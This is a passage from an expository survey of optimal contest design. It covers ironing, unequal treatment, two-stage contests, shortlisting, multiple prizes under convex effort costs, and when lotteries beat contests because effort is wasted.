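When ψₙ falls with ability over a range where it is positive, the designer has to iron it. Chawla and colleagues do this for the population used above to illustrate ironing, with types between 1 and 3. With two contestants and a designer who maximizes the best entry, the pool runs from 1.918 to 2.167. This range is narrower than the one for total effort and contains about a tenth of researchers.

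Everyone in the pool has the same winning chance and exerts the same effort, 1.199. A type just below the pool exerts 1.10 and a type just above it exerts 1.31, so nobody has a reason to submit anything between 1.10 and 1.31 except 1.199. Chawla and colleagues call the gaps on either side of 1.199 forbidden ranges. The designer rounds entries in these ranges down, so that 1.15 counts as 1.10 and 1.25 counts as 1.199, and divides the prize equally among those who tie for first place. Extra effort inside a gap then earns nothing, so she does not need to ban such entries.

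In this example, the minimum effort of about 0.57 raises the best entry from 1.013 to 1.052, while the rounding adds less than 0.1%.

The factor-of-two bound also fails under pooling. If the pool is wide, many contestants submit equally modest entries, and the designer uses only one of them.

### Favoring one of two identical contestants

The rules so far have treated all contestants alike. A designer who wants to maximize total effort from identical contestants gains nothing by favoring one, since the prize should go to whoever has the highest virtual value. But favoring one may improve the best entry, as Chawla and colleagues show with two contestants whose types follow F(θ) = θ^1.5.

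The best contest that treats both contestants equally has a minimum effort of 0.315, which a contestant of type 0.63 is just willing to meet, and an expected best entry of 0.396. The designer can instead guarantee contestant 1 the win if his effort reaches 0.681. Otherwise the higher effort wins, with the same minimum as before and ties going to contestant 2. Any effort by contestant 1 between 0.418 and 0.681 counts as 0.418. Contestant 1 takes the guarantee if his type is above 0.75. Contestant 2 knows this, so he never exerts more than 0.418, even if he is the highest type.

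The expected best entry is 0.397. Total effort falls from 0.505 to 0.495, but more of it comes from one contestant. When both contestants are strong, equal treatment makes both work hard and wastes one entry, while the guarantee makes one work hard and the other hold back.

The gain of 0.001 is tiny, and it depends on the distribution. With uniform types, a guarantee of this form lowers the expected best entry whatever the cut-off. Wasser and Zhang (2023), in *Differential treatment and the winner's effort in contests with incomplete information*, study the question more generally. They maximize the effort of the winner, who may not be the contestant with the highest effort once the rules favor someone. They identify conditions under which every optimal contest treats identical contestants differently, and they solve the uniform case completely. They add that unequal treatment is even more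 likely to help when the designer wants to maximize the highest effort.

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023) also find a contrast with total effort in a different model, in which two players compete for a prize whose value neither knows at first. The designer always maximizes total effort by giving both players the same information and using the scoring rule to offset any difference between them. If she cares about the winner's effort, she may do better to inform one player privately and favor the other in the scoring.

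These results may be hard to use in practice. Chawla and colleagues remark that people may find it socially unacceptable to favor one of two equal contestants, and a public funder could hardly defend doing so for a gain of 0.25%.

### Two-stage contests

Splitting the contest into rounds is a more promising way to concentrate effort. In *Contest Architecture*, Moldovanu and Sela (2004) divide contestants at random into equal divisions. The division winners meet in a final, and the winner takes the whole prize.

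Adding a final between the division winners does not change total effort. The ablest contestant wins his division and then the final, so each contestant has the same chance of winning as in a single contest, and payoff equivalence implies the same total effort. Prizes for the other finalists do not raise total effort either. Separate divisions with their own prizes and no final produce less total effort and a worse best entry than a single contest.

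For the best entry, a division into two halves followed by a final beats a single contest once there are enough contestants. Moldovanu and Sela explain this by looking at a very large field. Each finalist has beaten so many others that he is almost certainly close to the top ability, θ̄, and all the finalists know it. None of them can choose a predictable effort, because a rival would just exceed it. So they randomize, and with m finalists each exerts an effort below x with probability (x/θ̄)^(1/(m−1)). The highest of the m efforts then averages

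θ̄ · m/(2m − 1).

The expected best entry is 2/3 of the top ability with two finalists, 3/5 with three, and close to 1/2 with many. A single large contest also gives 1/2, so two finalists are best.

The advantage appears in small fields too if types are uniform. With four researchers in two semifinals, the best entry in the final averages 0.381, compared with 0.375 in a single contest. With ten researchers, the averages are 0.521 and 0.450. The optimum that Chawla and colleagues derive covers contests with a single round, in which each contestant chooses his effort knowing only his own type, so these results do not contradict it. A finalist chooses most of his effort after he learns that he has won his semifinal, and the semifinal losers waste little. With four researchers, the semifinals account for only 0.07 of a total effort of 0.60.

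Besides linear cost, the result assumes two things about the first round. First, finalists know that their rivals won but not how hard those rivals worked. If they could see each other's first-round effort, a contestant might adjust his own to mislead his next opponent. Second, first-round work does not carry over to the final. This second assumption fits a debating tournament better than a software contest in which finalists keep improving the same code.

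### Limits on entry

If a final with two contestants works so well, the designer might admit only two contestants in the first place. This can help even if she knows nothing about individuals and picks them at random. In one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples, the cost parameter ranges from ½ (the ablest) to 1, but almost everyone is close to ½. The best entry averages 1.21 with two contestants, more than with any other number, and this average approaches 1 as the field grows. When the cost parameter is uniform over the same range, however, every additional contestant raises the average best entry. Moldovanu and Sela note that many American defense competitions, including the one for the F-15 and F-16 engines, involved just two firms.

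The designer can often rank contestants before the contest. The start-up incubator Y Combinator interviews about the top 7% of its applicants, and the US National Science Foundation may ask for a letter of intent and discourage proposals with little chance. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives these examples and concludes that such limits are counterproductive, because in its analysis every contestant works hardest when the designer admits everyone.

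Most of the same researchers later reached the opposite answer. In *The Role of Prescreening in Auctions with Predictions*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) study an auctioneer who admits the bidders she predicts will value the object most. They mainly aim to maximize revenue, which corresponds to total effort in a contest, but also consider the highest bid. If her predictions are perfect and all bidders pay their bids, win or lose, each admitted bidder bids more when she admits fewer, and admitting two is best for both objectives.

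The two papers disagree about what a contestant should infer from being admitted. Suppose five researchers with uniform types register, the designer admits the best two, and one of them has type 0.5. Before admission, he had a 1/16 chance of being the ablest of the five and a 4/16 chance of being the second-ablest, so given that he was admitted, the chance that his rival is stronger is 80%. The 2022 formula makes it 97% because it ignores his own admission, which means that at most one of the others is better than he is. The later paper accounts for this, so its answer is right. When two of three researchers are admitted, the 2022 formula gives a researcher of type 1 an effort of 0.61, below the 0.67 he would exert in an open contest, but the correct effort is 0.77.

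With three registered researchers and two places, the best entry averages 0.425, compared with 0.333 in an open contest, and total effort rises from 0.50 to 0.62. This total exceeds 0.531, the most any contest could produce from three researchers if the designer knew only the distribution of ability, because here she also knows their ranking.

The result depends on contestants following a plan in which abler types work harder, which does not always exist. With perfect screening, it exists only if a contestant's ability divided by his chance of admission never falls as ability rises. This condition holds for the two researchers admitted from three, but not for two admitted from four. Such a plan can fail to exist because a weak researcher who gets in learns that the others were weak, while a strong one learns little, so the strong one may have less reason to work than the weak one.

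Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Everyone Can Submit*, avoid this problem by having the designer announce the ability of the best contestant she rejected. The admitted contestants then know that their rivals' abilities are independent draws from the part of the distribution above that point. This makes it an ordinary contest, with exactly one equilibrium in which everyone uses the same plan, whatever the distribution. A single prize maximizes both the best entry and total effort, and the size of the shortlist does not affect total effort. As the number of registrants grows, a shortlist of two maximizes the best entry, which is 4/3 of the best entry in an open contest. This is the same ratio, ⅔ to ½, as in Moldovanu and Sela's final.

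The designs compare as follows for ten researchers with uniform types. Total effort in the third row includes both rounds.

| Design | Best entry | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| One open contest | 0.450 | 0.818 |
| One open contest, minimum effort 1/11 | 0.455 | 0.779 |
| Two divisions and a final | 0.521 | 0.818 |
| Best two admitted, cut-off announced | 0.553 | 0.818 |

With three researchers and two places, announcing the cut-off lowers the best entry from 0.425 to 0.354, and total effort falls back to 0.50. In return, the designer gets an equilibrium she can rely on when there are more contestants.

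Liu and colleagues prove that a shortlist of two is best for uniform types with any number of registrants, but they also construct a distribution for which a longer shortlist does better in a small field. In their simulations, the designer sees a score made up of 60% true ability and 40% random noise, so she sometimes rejects the best contestant, but a shortlist of two still beats the open contest for all three distributions they try. If the designer's predictions contain no information, Sun and colleagues find that she should admit everyone to maximize total effort, although a limit may still raise the highest bid.

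## The case for several prizes when effort gets harder

Linear cost is a simplification because most work gets harder as it goes on. Moldovanu and Sela mention the economist Avinash Dixit, who offers $20 to the student who claps longest at the end of his game theory course. They report from their own tests that the pain of clapping rises steeply with time, and they recommend several prizes.

Convex cost gives the designer a reason to spread the work among more people. If an effort of *a* costs a², a researcher who bears a cost of 0.64 exerts an effort of 0.8, while four researchers who split that cost equally exert 0.4 each, or 1.6 in total. A winner-take-all prize instead puts most of the cost on the ablest. However, the designer can spread the work only by dividing the prize, and a more even split weakens the competition that makes people work.

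### Equal costs, unequal efforts

The revelation principle and payoff equivalence still hold when the cost of effort is convex, so each type's chances of winning still determine its expected cost. In an auction, they also determine the seller's expected revenue, a result known as revenue equivalence. That result fails in a contest with convex cost, because the same expected cost can come with different amounts of expected effort.

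Suppose the two researchers from before have an effort cost of a². Under winner-take-all, both work before the foundation decides. Type 0.8 bears a cost of 0.32 and exerts √0.32, or 0.57. Suppose instead that each researcher promises an effort, and only the one who promises more gets the grant and does the work. Type 0.8 still wins 80% of the time and still bears 0.32 on average, so he bears 0.40 when he wins. His effort is then √0.40, or 0.63, but he exerts it only 80% of the time, which averages 0.51. Averaged across all types, the pair's total effort is 0.71 under winner-take-all and 0.57 under promises. Each type has the same chance of winning and the same expected payoff under both rules, but the foundation gets a fifth less effort under promises.

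### Why effort should depend only on a contestant's own type

Zhang explains the difference by matching the contest to an auction with risk-averse bidders, where −a is the bidder's wealth. Convex cost then means that each further pound he pays hurts more than the last, which makes him risk-averse. Such a bidder would rather pay 50 pounds for certain than toss a coin between paying nothing and paying 100. A seller who removes the uncertainty can therefore charge him more on average. In the same way, a designer gains by asking a contestant for the same effort whoever his rivals turn out to be.

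The proof takes any scheme and replaces its uncertain efforts with certain ones.

1. Start with a scheme in which everyone reports his type truthfully. The effort ã that it demands from type θ may depend on the rivals' reports or on a draw of lots.
2. Keep the rule for awarding the prize. Replace ã with a single effort b(θ) that costs as much as ã did on average, so that c(b(θ)) = E[c(ã)].
3. Anyone who reports θ now has the same winning chance and bears the same expected cost as before. Nobody gains from a false report, and nobody wants to leave.
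4. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so E[c(ã)] ≥ c(E[ã]). Hence c(b(θ)) ≥ c(E[ã]), and since cost rises with effort, b(θ) ≥ E[ã].

The new scheme draws at least as much effort from every type, and strictly more if the cost is strictly convex and the old effort varied. Zhang calls such schemes all-pay mechanisms. The proof still works if contestants have different cost functions or come from different populations.

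An ordinary contest already has this property, since contestants choose their effort before they learn how strong their rivals are. Zhang also proves that the designer can produce any feasible winning chances that never fall with ability by using a contest in which higher effort never earns a smaller prize. So no scheme produces more total effort than the best contest. Adding preliminary rounds or parallel divisions cannot raise total effort either, as long as a contestant's cost depends on his total effort over all rounds.

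### The designer's problem

What remains is to choose the winning chances. The designer maximizes

n ∫₀¹ c⁻¹( θQ(θ) − ∫₀ᶿ Q(t) dt ) f(θ) dθ,

where c⁻¹, the inverse of the cost function, turns the cost borne into effort. With a cost of a², it is the square root. Her choice of Q has to meet three conditions:

- Q(θ) lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as θ rises.
- For every θ, the integral of Q(t)f(t) from θ to 1 is at most (1 − F(θ)ⁿ)/n.
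- The integral of Q(t)f(t) over all types is exactly 1/n.

The middle condition, the feasibility constraint, is the earlier limit on the share of the prize that can go to contestants above θ, divided by n, the number of contestants. The last condition requires the designer to award the whole prize every time.

The designer loses nothing here by treating everyone alike. Suppose two identical contestants faced different schedules of winning chances. Swapping the schedules would give the same total effort. Giving both contestants the average of the two would give at least as much, because c⁻¹ is concave, so evening out the cost of effort between them cannot lower the total.

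The same reasoning shows that adding contestants always raises total effort when cost is strictly convex. A designer with six contestants could ignore one and run the best contest for five. If she instead lets all six work and then ignores one at random, each contestant's chance of winning falls by a sixth, but six people now share the total cost that five bore before. Because cost is strictly convex, they produce more effort in total.

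Convex cost makes the problem harder because the objective is no longer linear in Q. With linear cost, Myerson's method turns average effort into a sum of virtual values, so the designer can decide who gets the prize separately for each combination of types. With convex cost, the value of giving type 0.8 the grant against a rival of type 0.7 depends on how hard type 0.8 already works. That depends on his chances against every other rival and, through his information rent, on the chances of every weaker type. The designer must therefore choose the whole schedule of winning chances at once, subject to a limit at every level of ability. For the corresponding auctions with risk-averse bidders, Zhang notes that explicit solutions are generally unknown.

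### A virtual value that depends on the allocation

Zhang solves the problem for identical contestants by working out what a small change in Q does to total effort. Write a(θ) for the effort of type θ under some schedule Q, and c′ for the marginal cost of effort. The gain from giving type θ a little more of the prize is

J(θ) = θ/c′(a(θ)) − (1/f(θ)) ∫_θ¹ f(s)/c′(a(s)) ds.

As in Myerson's virtual value, ψ, the first term is the gain from type θ and the second is the loss from abler types. The factor 1/c′ is new and converts cost into effort. A contestant who already works hard has a high marginal cost, so he adds little effort for each unit of extra cost. With linear cost, c′ is 1 everywhere and J reduces to ψ.

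Myerson's designer can calculate ψ from the distribution of ability before she chooses anything, but J depends on how hard each type works, and therefore on the schedule the designer is trying to choose. Zhang's theorem avoids this problem by evaluating J under winner-take-all. A single prize for the highest effort maximizes total effort if and only if J, calculated this way, never falls as ability rises.

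If J falls over some range, the designer can raise total effort by moving a little of the prize from the abler types in that range to the weaker ones, and the feasibility constraint never prevents this. If J never falls, only transfers towards abler types could help, and these are impossible because winner-take-all already gives abler types as much as the constraint allows. Because the objective is concave and the constraints are linear, a schedule that no small change can improve is optimal.

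A falling J also calls for a different remedy from a falling ψ. Moving part of the prize from one type to another doesn't change ψ, so Myerson's designer keeps moving it until the two types have equal chances, which pools them. With convex cost, each transfer from abler to weaker types makes the weaker types work harder and the abler ones ease off, which narrows the gap in J. The designer stops when J is equal across the range, and abler contestants still have better chances at that point. She therefore offers several prizes of decreasing size where Myerson's designer would declare a tie.

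Zhang proves that the best schedule contains only two patterns. Over some ranges of ability J rises, and a contestant in such a range wins the whole prize if he is the ablest. Over the others J is constant, and the ablest contestant shares the prize with any rivals in the same range. The proof assumes that the density of types does not fall too steeply. If the marginal cost of effort is zero at zero effort, as it is when the cost is a², the density must not fall at all.

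### Quadratic cost and uniform ability

Let the cost be a² and let ability be uniform between 0 and 1. Under winner-take-all, type θ bears a cost of ((n−1)/n)θⁿ, so his effort is √((n−1)/n) · θ^(n/2). Substituting this into J and differentiating gives

J′(θ) = ¼ √(n/(n−1)) · (4 − n) θ^(−n/2).

J rises with type when there are two or three contestants, is flat when there are four, and falls when there are five or more. A single prize is therefore best for up to four contestants. With six contestants, J is 1.37 for type 0.5 and 0.55 for type 1, so the designer would gain about two and a half times as much by giving a little more of the prize to type 0.5 as by giving it to type 1.

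For five or more contestants, she needs the schedule that makes J flat. Here 1/c′ is 1/(2√C), where C is the cost a type bears. Setting the slope of J to zero shows that 1/√C must be proportional to 1/θ², so C = Kθ⁴ for some constant K. The payoff formula then gives Q(θ) = (4K/3)θ³. Adding the same chance for everybody would use up the prize without drawing any effort, so Q contains no constant. The average winning chance has to be 1/n, which makes K = 3/n. The best schedule and the effort it produces are

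Q(θ) = 4θ³/n and a(θ) = √(3/n) · θ².

Zhang derives the prizes by rank that produce this schedule. With five contestants, the first prize is 4/5 and the second is 1/5. With six, the prizes are 2/3, 4/15 and 1/15, and with n contestants there are n − 3 prizes.

The designer can get the same result by letting everyone work, then drawing four entries at random and giving the whole prize to the best of them. A contestant of type θ is drawn with probability 4/n and then beats the other three with probability θ³. With five contestants, the best entry is drawn 4/5 of the time, and otherwise the second-best entry wins.

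She has to draw the four after the work is done. If she drew them beforehand, only those four would work, and total effort would be 1.15 however many people had applied.

| Contestants | Number of prizes | First prize | Total effort, best prizes | Total effort, single prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.40 | 1.83 | 1.58 |
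| 20 | 17 | 0.20 | 2.58 | 1.77 |

With five contestants, the second prize raises total effort by only 1%. With 20, the best prizes produce 46% more effort than a single prize. Total effort from a single prize never exceeds 2, while with n contestants the best prizes produce √(n/3), which grows without limit.

The extra effort comes from the middle of the field. With 20 contestants, the individual efforts are:

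| Type | Single prize | 17 prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.097 |
| 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.248 |
| 0.9 | 0.340 | 0.314 |
| 1.0 | 0.975 | 0.387 |

Contestants as a group are also better off with several prizes than with one. Zhang finds that with four or more contestants, the best schedule keeps their total cost at 3/5 and their joint payoff at 1/5. Under a single prize, the joint payoff of 20 contestants would be only 1/21. Cutting a field of eight to five would leave the contestants' joint payoff unchanged and reduce the total effort the designer receives, so a regulator who cares about contestants' welfare has no reason to do it.

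These prizes suit a designer who uses everyone's work but are a poor choice for one who uses only the best entry. With 20 contestants and the same quadratic cost, the best entry averages 0.65 under a single prize and 0.35 under the 17 prizes.

### How convex the cost has to be

The calculation works for any cost of the form aᵖ with p greater than 1. Under winner-take-all, J never falls as long as

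n ≤ 2p/(p − 1).

With a cubic cost, a single prize is therefore best for at most three contestants, and with an exponent of 4/3 it is best for up to eight. Zhang gives eight as the limit for an exponent of 5/4, but the condition gives ten. As the cost approaches linear, the limit goes to infinity, which agrees with the earlier result that a single prize is always best when cost is linear.

At the other extreme, the limit approaches two as p grows. The designer in effect draws two entries at random and rewards the better one, which for five contestants means prizes of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and nothing. So with uniform ability, prizes fall with rank however steep the cost is. The competing result, equal prizes for everyone but the last, comes from models in which ability is not private.

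Two of Zhang's results are more general. When ability is uniformly distributed, making the cost more convex can only make a single prize less likely to be best. For any distribution of ability and any convex cost with c′(0) = 0, a single prize stops being best once there are enough contestants.

### Two prizes and the middling contestant

Moldovanu and Sela had already compared one prize with two and shown that convex cost can justify the second. As with linear cost, a second prize makes the most able contestants work less and makes weak and middling contestants, who are more likely to come second than first, work harder.

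Write A(θ) for the cost that type θ bears per unit of first prize, and B(θ) for the cost he bears per unit of second prize. Moldovanu and Sela's condition is that a second prize raises total effort exactly when the average of

(B(θ) − A(θ)) / c′(a(θ))

over all types is positive, where a(θ) is effort under a single prize. With linear cost, the average is always negative. Convex cost gives more weight to weaker types, whose marginal cost is low, and those are the types for whom B exceeds A.

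With uniform types,

B(θ) − A(θ) = (n−2)θⁿ⁻¹ − (n−1)θⁿ,

which is positive for types below (n−2)/(n−1). The plain average is −2/(n(n+1)), so a second prize reduces effort when cost is linear. With a cost of a², the weights are proportional to θ^(−n/2), and the weighted average is proportional to (n−4)/(n(n+2)). A second prize therefore pays from five contestants on, exactly where J starts to fall. The two tests need not agree for other distributions. As Zhang points out, a single prize may beat every pair of prizes and still lose to a finer division.

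Moldovanu and Sela give an example with three contestants, a quadratic cost, and a cost parameter uniform between ½ and 1. The best two prizes are about 0.63 and 0.37, and they raise total effort from 1.72 with a single prize to 1.79, about 4%.

A second prize helps here with only three contestants because they are closer in ability. The weakest type is half as able as the strongest, whereas uniform types between 0 and 1 include people with almost no ability. Zhang proves that a wider spread of ability favors a single prize when types are uniform and cost is quadratic. The change is abrupt, because a single prize is never exactly best if the weakest type has any ability at all, even with two contestants. Under winner-take-all he does no work, so his marginal cost is zero, and any ability above zero then makes J infinite at the bottom. With two contestants, the designer would split the prize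 when both efforts are low.

A second prize may mainly encourage weak contestants, but in the same example Moldovanu and Sela find that it still benefits a designer who could keep them out with an entry fee. With a single prize, any entry fee lowers her payoff, so her best fee is zero, and she still does better with two prizes.

### Very large contests

Sales contests and national grant schemes can have thousands of entrants, and contests that large are easier to analyze. Olszewski and Siegel (2016) prove in *Large Contests* that when there are many contestants, every equilibrium comes close to an outcome in which prizes go to contestants in order of ability, so a contestant at the 80th percentile of ability gets a prize very near the 80th percentile of prizes.

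The reason is the law of large numbers. A contestant does not know who his rivals are, but with enough of them he knows almost exactly where a given effort will rank. Olszewski and Siegel (2015, online appendix) show that, with n contestants, the chance that his percentile rank differs from its expected value by more than δ is at most 2·exp(−2δ²(n−1)). With 1,001 contestants, the chance of being more than five percentage points off is below 1.4%. Each contestant then in effect faces a schedule that assigns a prize to every level of effort.

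In a large field, the feasibility constraint also reduces to little more than a budget limit. With uniform types, the chance that at least one contestant has a type above 0.9 is 88% for a field of 20 and over 99.99% for a field of 100. Olszewski and Siegel (2020), in *Performance-maximizing large contests*, use this simplification to choose the prize at each percentile. Their marginal gain has the same form as J but also depends on the prizes themselves. It only has to equal one number, the marginal value of the budget, at every percentile where the prize is neither zero nor the largest allowed.

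They find that with strictly convex cost, the best prizes fall gradually with rank, with no large group sharing the same intermediate prize. If the first unit of effort costs almost nothing, nearly every contestant should get something. Even the smallest prize then draws effort from someone who would otherwise make none, and this outweighs the effort lost when abler contestants ease off.

For quadratic cost, uniform ability and a budget of Y per contestant, the optimal prize at percentile z (as a fraction) is 4z³Y. Setting Y to 1/n gives the earlier schedule for five or more contestants. For a company with 10,000 salespeople and a million dollars, Y is $100. The top prize is about $400, the median salesperson gets $50, and the top tenth share about a third of the money.

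Companies often cap individual prizes. If the cap is $200, the top third should all get $200 and the rest should get gradually smaller prizes. Average effort falls by only about 4%. If the cap is below $160, the company should not spend the whole budget, because extra money for weaker salespeople would discourage the stronger ones more than it encouraged the weaker ones.

Diminishing returns to prize money are a separate reason to divide the prize, but they have less effect at the bottom of the field. With linear cost and uniform ability, the weaker half of contestants receives nothing under Olszewski and Siegel's conditions, however quickly the value of extra prize money falls. Convex cost extends prizes to the weaker half.

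Valvassori Bolgè studies the opposite case, in which all contestants in a large field are equally able. Suppose a quarter of the applicants can receive grants, each grant is worth 1, and effort a costs a². If the grants go to the highest efforts, a quarter of the applicants exert an effort of 1 and the others stay out, for an average of 0.25. If the funder instead draws lots among everyone who reaches an effort of 0.5, each applicant's expected winnings equal his cost of 0.25, so they all take part and average effort doubles to 0.5. The lottery maximizes total effort here because it shares the cost equally. If the field contains several levels of ability, the best rule can have more steps, up to one more than the number of levels. With a continuous range of ability, the best rule is the smooth curve above.

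### What the result depends on

Zhang's solution requires all contestants' abilities to be drawn from the same distribution. If a junior and a senior researcher have different distributions of ability, each should still exert an effort that depends only on their own ability, but the best prizes may favor one of them, so the higher effort need not earn the larger prize. The limits on what the two can expect to win also become more complicated, and the method no longer applies. Olszewski and Siegel allow such differences, but only in large fields, where only the average distribution of ability matters.

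Zhang also assumes that the designer always awards the whole prize. If the designer can keep it, a single contest with a minimum effort is still the best format, but Zhang's solution for the prizes does not cover this case. For two researchers with uniform ability and quadratic cost, the best minimum effort under winner-take-all is about 0.2. It raises total effort by 2%, from 0.707 to 0.722, compared with 25% when cost is linear. Excluding weak contestants loses more effort when cost is convex. Without a minimum, type 0.4 exerts 0.28 when cost is quadratic and only 0.08 when it is linear.

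The case for several prizes also assumes that contestants cannot choose how much risk to take. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) let contestants choose both their effort and the distribution of the luck that affects their results, as a researcher does when choosing between a safe project and a long shot. They find that a single prize then maximizes expected effort for a wide range of cost functions, including convex ones. Several prizes are therefore easier to justify for work with predictable results, such as revising for an exam, than for research or investment, where contestants can choose their risk.

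## The case for lotteries when effort is wasted

Every designer so far has had a use for effort, but often nobody does. Promoters give concert tickets to whoever queues longest, welfare offices ration benefits by making the application form long, and Bitcoin gives the right to publish the next block of transactions to whoever solves a computing puzzle whose answer has no other use. Ezra, Schoepflin and Shaulker (2024), in *Multi-Parameter Mechanisms for Consumer Surplus Maximization*, describe such forms and puzzles as effort used in place of money. Chakravarty and Kaplan (2009), in *Optimal Allocation without Transfer Payments*, give grant applications as another example. Few researchers would start a project by writing a detailed, polished proposal if no money depended on it, so at least part of that work is waste.

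Prices and queues both sort people by how much they want something, but the seller keeps the money, while the hours spent in a queue are lost. A designer who cannot use money and does not need the effort therefore faces Hartline and Roughgarden's money-burning problem, which is to maximize prize value minus effort cost. Their motivation came from computer networks, which can delay traffic or make the sender of an e-mail perform a computation but often cannot charge anyone.

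Suppose two people value a flat at 0.9 and 0.4. If the flat goes to the one who wants it more, he has to waste effort worth 0.4 to keep the other from outbidding him, which leaves the pair with a total of 0.5. A coin toss takes no effort and gives them 0.65 on average. The toss does better whenever the higher value is less than three times the lower one.

### The virtual value for utility

The designer does not know the two values, so she has to compare averages. The average payoff of a contestant is U(0), the payoff of the lowest type, plus the average information rent from Myerson's analysis:

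average payoff = U(0) + ∫ Q(θ) [(1 − F(θ))/f(θ)] f(θ) dθ.

Hartline and Roughgarden call the expression in square brackets the virtual value for utility. It is one over the hazard rate, and it is the rent term that Myerson's designer subtracts from θ. An extra unit of the prize is worth θ to type θ, of which ψ(θ) turns into effort and (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) stays with the contestants.

Giving type θ a better chance of winning benefits only the contestants abler than θ, because they could pass for that type. Raising the weakest type's chance therefore benefits every abler contestant, while raising the ablest type's chance benefits no one.

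For the two researchers with uniform types, the virtual value for utility is 1 − θ, which falls as ability rises. The foundation would therefore prefer to give the grant to the weaker researcher, but a researcher's chance of winning cannot fall as ability rises. Ironing then gives every type the same chance of winning, so a lottery is best.

The same holds whenever the hazard rate rises with ability, as it does for the uniform and normal distributions. Q never falls as ability rises and the virtual value for utility never rises, so the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. The average of Q is at most 1/n, and the average of the virtual value for utility is the average type, provided the lowest type is 0. The joint payoff of all n contestants is therefore at most the average type, which a lottery achieves.

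### Three cases with two contestants

The verdict changes when the hazard rate is constant or falls. The table compares a lottery with winner-take-all for three distributions of ability.

| Distribution | Virtual value for utility | Winner's value, contest | Total effort, contest | Joint payoff, contest | Joint payoff, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1 − θ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
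| Exponential, F = 1 − e^(−θ) | 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F = 1 − (1 + θ)^(−3) | (1 + θ)/3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With two contestants, total effort in the contest equals the weaker one's value on average, so their joint payoff is the average gap between their values. A contest does better than a lottery when the ablest contestant is usually far ahead of the next. In the exponential case, the gain from choosing the abler contestant exactly offsets the effort, and every rule that always awards the prize gives the same joint payoff of 1. In the third case, very high values are more common, and the hazard rate falls as ability rises.

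These differences grow with the number of contestants. With ten, the contest's joint payoff is 0.09 for uniform types, 1 for exponential types and 0.98 in the third case, while the lottery's payoffs do not change.

With uniform types, even the strongest researchers do at least as well under a lottery as in the contest. A researcher of type θ expects θ/2 from a coin toss and θ²/2 from the contest, so type 0.8 gets 0.40 instead of 0.32. Only type 1 is indifferent. In the third case the contest gives the higher total payoff, but only types above 0.62, about 24% of the population, prefer it.

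Chakravarty and Kaplan point out that fairness does not settle the choice either. The losers of a contest are worse off than the losers of a lottery, because they have worked for nothing, but they have less reason to envy the winners, who worked harder for the prize. The manager of a block of flats in Exeter defended selling to the first people in the queue as the fairest method, and a council in Brighton said the same of allocating school places by lottery.

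### The same result for cartels, unequal contestants and many prizes

Economists had met this problem earlier in collusive auctions, where bidders want to keep the price low because whatever they pay the auctioneer is lost to the group. McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, found that if the members cannot pay one another, they can do no better than submit identical bids and let the auctioneer choose among them. Chakravarty and Kaplan explain that this holds when the hazard rate rises. When it falls, the members should bid against each other as if there were no cartel.

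Condorelli's *What money can't buy* (2012) allows contestants from different populations and prizes of different quality. If the hazard rates are increasing, the designer should rank contestants by their expected values and ask for no effort. In the example with a junior researcher whose type is between 0 and 1 and a senior whose type is between 0 and 2, Myerson's designer handicaps the senior to make him work. A designer who regards effort as waste gives the senior the grant without a contest, for an average value of 1.

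If the hazard rates fall and all contestants come from the same population, the prizes in Condorelli's model go to those who bear the highest costs. The ranking of contestants does not depend on how scarce the prizes are, because the virtual value for utility, like Myerson's, does not depend on the number of contestants or prizes.

Scarcity can still matter to a designer choosing between two imperfect rules. In an example from Chakravarty and Kaplan, when two people compete for one prize, a contest has a payoff of 0.145 and a lottery 0.137. With a third person, the contest's payoff falls to 0.134 and the lottery does better. If there is also a second prize, the contest does better again. Chakravarty and Kaplan use this example to explain why earlier comparisons of queues with lotteries found that scarcity favors the lottery.

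### When even the weakest contestant wants the prize

Hartline and Roughgarden's formula leaves out U(0), the payoff of the lowest type. The omission makes no difference if that type places no value on the prize. If he values it at a > 0, the best scheme requires no effort from him, so his expected payoff is a times his probability of winning. Chakravarty and Kaplan add this payoff as a separate term.

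When the hazard rate rises with type, the extra term changes the size of the payoff, but a lottery remains best because no other rule gives the weakest type a better chance of winning. With types uniform between 1 and 2, for example, the virtual values average 0.5, but the lottery is worth 1.5 once the extra term is included.

When the hazard rate is falling, a lottery can still beat the contest. If everyone's value in the third case above rises by 1, the contest's joint payoff stays at 0.6, because the winner's value and total effort both rise by 1. The lottery's payoff rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and an increase of just over 0.1 would have been enough to put it ahead. The best rule lets the top 1% of types win outright and draws lots among the rest, but this adds less than 0.01 to the lottery's 1.5.

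Chakravarty and Kaplan prove that if applicants' values for the prize have an upper limit and effort is costly even for the ablest, adding the same large enough amount to every applicant's value makes a plain lottery best. Lotteries therefore suit prizes that all applicants want a great deal, such as a subsidized flat, better than prizes that matter to only a few.

### Caps on effort and guaranteed places

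A pure contest can be best only if there is no upper limit on how much someone might value the prize, or if effort costs the ablest type nothing. If the population has a highest type, the hazard rate grows without limit near the top, so the virtual value for utility falls there and the designer should pool the strongest types.

She can do this by capping the effort that counts. In one of Chakravarty and Kaplan's examples, rescaled so that values run from 0 to 1, F(θ) = √θ, so most people value the prize little. The virtual value for utility is 2√θ(1 − √θ), which rises until θ = ¼ and then falls. With two contestants, a lottery and a contest both give an expected total utility, net of effort, of 0.333. The best rule caps effort at 0.029, which pools all types above 1/16, three quarters of the population, and gives 0.368. A ticket office could apply such a rule by letting everyone who has queued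 for a set time enter a draw. Any tickets left over would go to those who queued for less time, in order of how long they waited.

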